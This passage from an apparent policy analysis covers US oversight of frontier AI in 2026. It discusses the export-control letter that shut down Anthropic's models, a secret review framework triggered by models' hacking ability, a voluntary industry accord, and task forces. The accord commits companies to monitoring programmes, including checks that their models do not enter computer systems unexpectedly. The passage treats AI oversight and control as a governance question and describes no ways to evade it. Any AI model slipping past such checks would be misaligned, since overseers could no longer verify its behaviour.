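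Commerce said much less. It at first declined to comment on the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government had not published it. After the partial exemption, a spokesman said that Commerce had worked to protect security while keeping America in the lead. The clearest indications of the government's reasoning are the provision on military intelligence and Lutnick's later reference to diversion. Both suggest that the government feared a foreign intelligence service would get hold of the models' hacking abilities. Officials may well have had classified evidence for this, but without at least a summary of it, nobody outside the government can judge whether the response was proportionate.

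Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act, which appeared six weeks later, would require written findings and offer the developer a hearing, neither of which Commerce's letter provided.

Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. The administration's next actions toward OpenAI suggest that it had a more general policy, though it treated the two companies differently.

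### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked it to. Lee took this as evidence that Anthropic was not a special case (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

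Officials finished the framework under Executive Order 14409 at the start of August but decided not to publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report by Ramkumar (2026). The framework asks developers to submit closed American models for government review if they show state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks. People familiar with it expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, the parent of xAI. They also warned that the companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

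American open-weight models are exempt. The administration wanted to avoid slowing innovation, and the exemption spares companies such as Nvidia, which gives its models away. It is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall published weights. Export law does not cover published weights either. The exemption adds little risk while open models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones, but would add much more if they caught up.

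In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that these steps amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but notes that Commerce had shown it could remove a model from the market, and that OpenAI then held back its own model when asked and released it widely only after officials agreed. He concludes that the programme was voluntary in name only, and warns that a president could use secret terms to favour a friendly company, or to give one political party early access and deny it to the other.

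Lutnick's statement when he lifted the controls supports this argument. He said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. Executives also told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky.

A formal licensing system forbids an activity, sets criteria for permission, and punishes anyone who proceeds without permission. The June letter included a prohibition and penalties but no stated criteria. The framework has no penalties, as far as outsiders know. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 on schedule, and Commerce would then have had to decide whether to send another letter on the same doubtful legal basis. "Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on two or three companies in the summer of 2026, but it exaggerates the government's legal position. A developer with a strong case and enough money could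 have refused. None appears to have tried, as one would expect when a shutdown would hurt a company more than a few weeks' delay.

Secrecy makes the pressure stronger, because a developer unsure whether a model is covered has to ask. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She objects to the secrecy about which models are covered, because export rules have long stated publicly which chips or encryption products need a licence, even where the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

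The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the order for relying on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies to test models and leaving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in a supporting role, although NIST houses the government's existing centre for evaluating models. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging whether a model can break into computers, but a poor one for producing results that other developers and the public can learn from.

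### The September accord and the Clayton task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists the companies' four commitments: to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, form internal teams to do this monitoring, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to supervise the teams. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it imposes no legal penalty on companies that break their commitments.

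Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force coordinates federal policy. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

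Trump did not say what powers the force would have. Clayton said he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where banks and regulators worked out risk models together. The comparison makes the accord seem stronger than it is, because a bank regulator can examine a bank's books and punish the bank. Clayton also said the force would review existing law and possible steps for Congress, and he argued that moving slowly was itself dangerous because an adversary might get there first.

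On 15 October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force had adopted its charter. The next day, Stan (2026) described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* the force's instruction to AI laboratories to report incidents and its warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". California's law already required such reports, with fines for large developers. Public accounts of the force's warning mention no comparable penalty.

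The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, write guidance on them and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Its founding memorandum concentrates on foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other offences. The memorandum gives the department no role in deciding whether a developer may release a model.

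The most definite result so far came on 3 December, when members of Clayton's force met the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carries the Reuters summary of the deadlines they set:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
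- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls, and aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

These commitments resemble the audits and frameworks that Congress has been considering, but the companies choose the auditor, write the standards, and have part of their own board judge the result. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and other interested groups take part. That is possible, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is working unless the auditors publish something.

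The force had not published its report as of early December. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, or about 12 February if they run from the adoption of the charter. The review framework was still secret when Conner wrote in October, and no later publication of it is known.

### Capability at release instead of compute at training

The 2023 order and the rule that BIS drafted under it were based on how many operations a developer would use, while the 2026 order is based on how well the finished model can hack. The table compares the draft reporting rule with the two instruments of 2026.

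| | Draft DPA reporting rule, 2024 | Review framework, 2026 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Top hacking ability on a classified benchmark, in a closed model | Named models |
| When | Each quarter, including before training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Three days after the announcement of the models |
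| What the developer does | Reports plans, security and test results | Gives officials access to the model | Obtains a licence before any foreign person has access |
| Legal power | Section 705 of the DPA | None needed, because it is voluntary | ECRA and the EAR, both disputed |
| Penalty | Fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison | None known | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
| Public terms | Yes | No | No, until Bloomberg obtained the letter |

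Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre at hacking. The developer would have had to report to BIS under the 2024 draft rule, but the 2026 framework does not cover the model. Suppose another developer distils a small model with 5 × 10^25 operations, does not release the weights, and finds that the model is very good at breaking into networks. The draft rule would not have required a report, but under the 2026 framework the government would ask to see the model. The capability test sorts these two models better for the danger that the order addresses.

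The same test defines covered frontier models by their cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but had only ordinary skill with computers. The 2023 order, by contrast, called for test results on biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this change as a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against outside attack.

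The draft rule would usually have given BIS months of notice of a large training run, but BIS might have received the test results only after the release. The 2026 framework lets officials examine the model itself before outsiders get it, which gives them far better evidence. However, they may not learn of the training run until the developer contacts them, which is too late to prevent an earlier theft of the weights or an accident inside the company.

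The older approach was more predictable for companies. A developer could calculate its operations, compare them with the threshold and know its obligations. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June 2026 some people in the industry wanted a return to the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. De Mooy suggests combining the old and new approaches. The government would keep its hacking tests classified but publish a screen based on compute or capability, and update it as models improved, so that developers would know in advance whether to expect a review.
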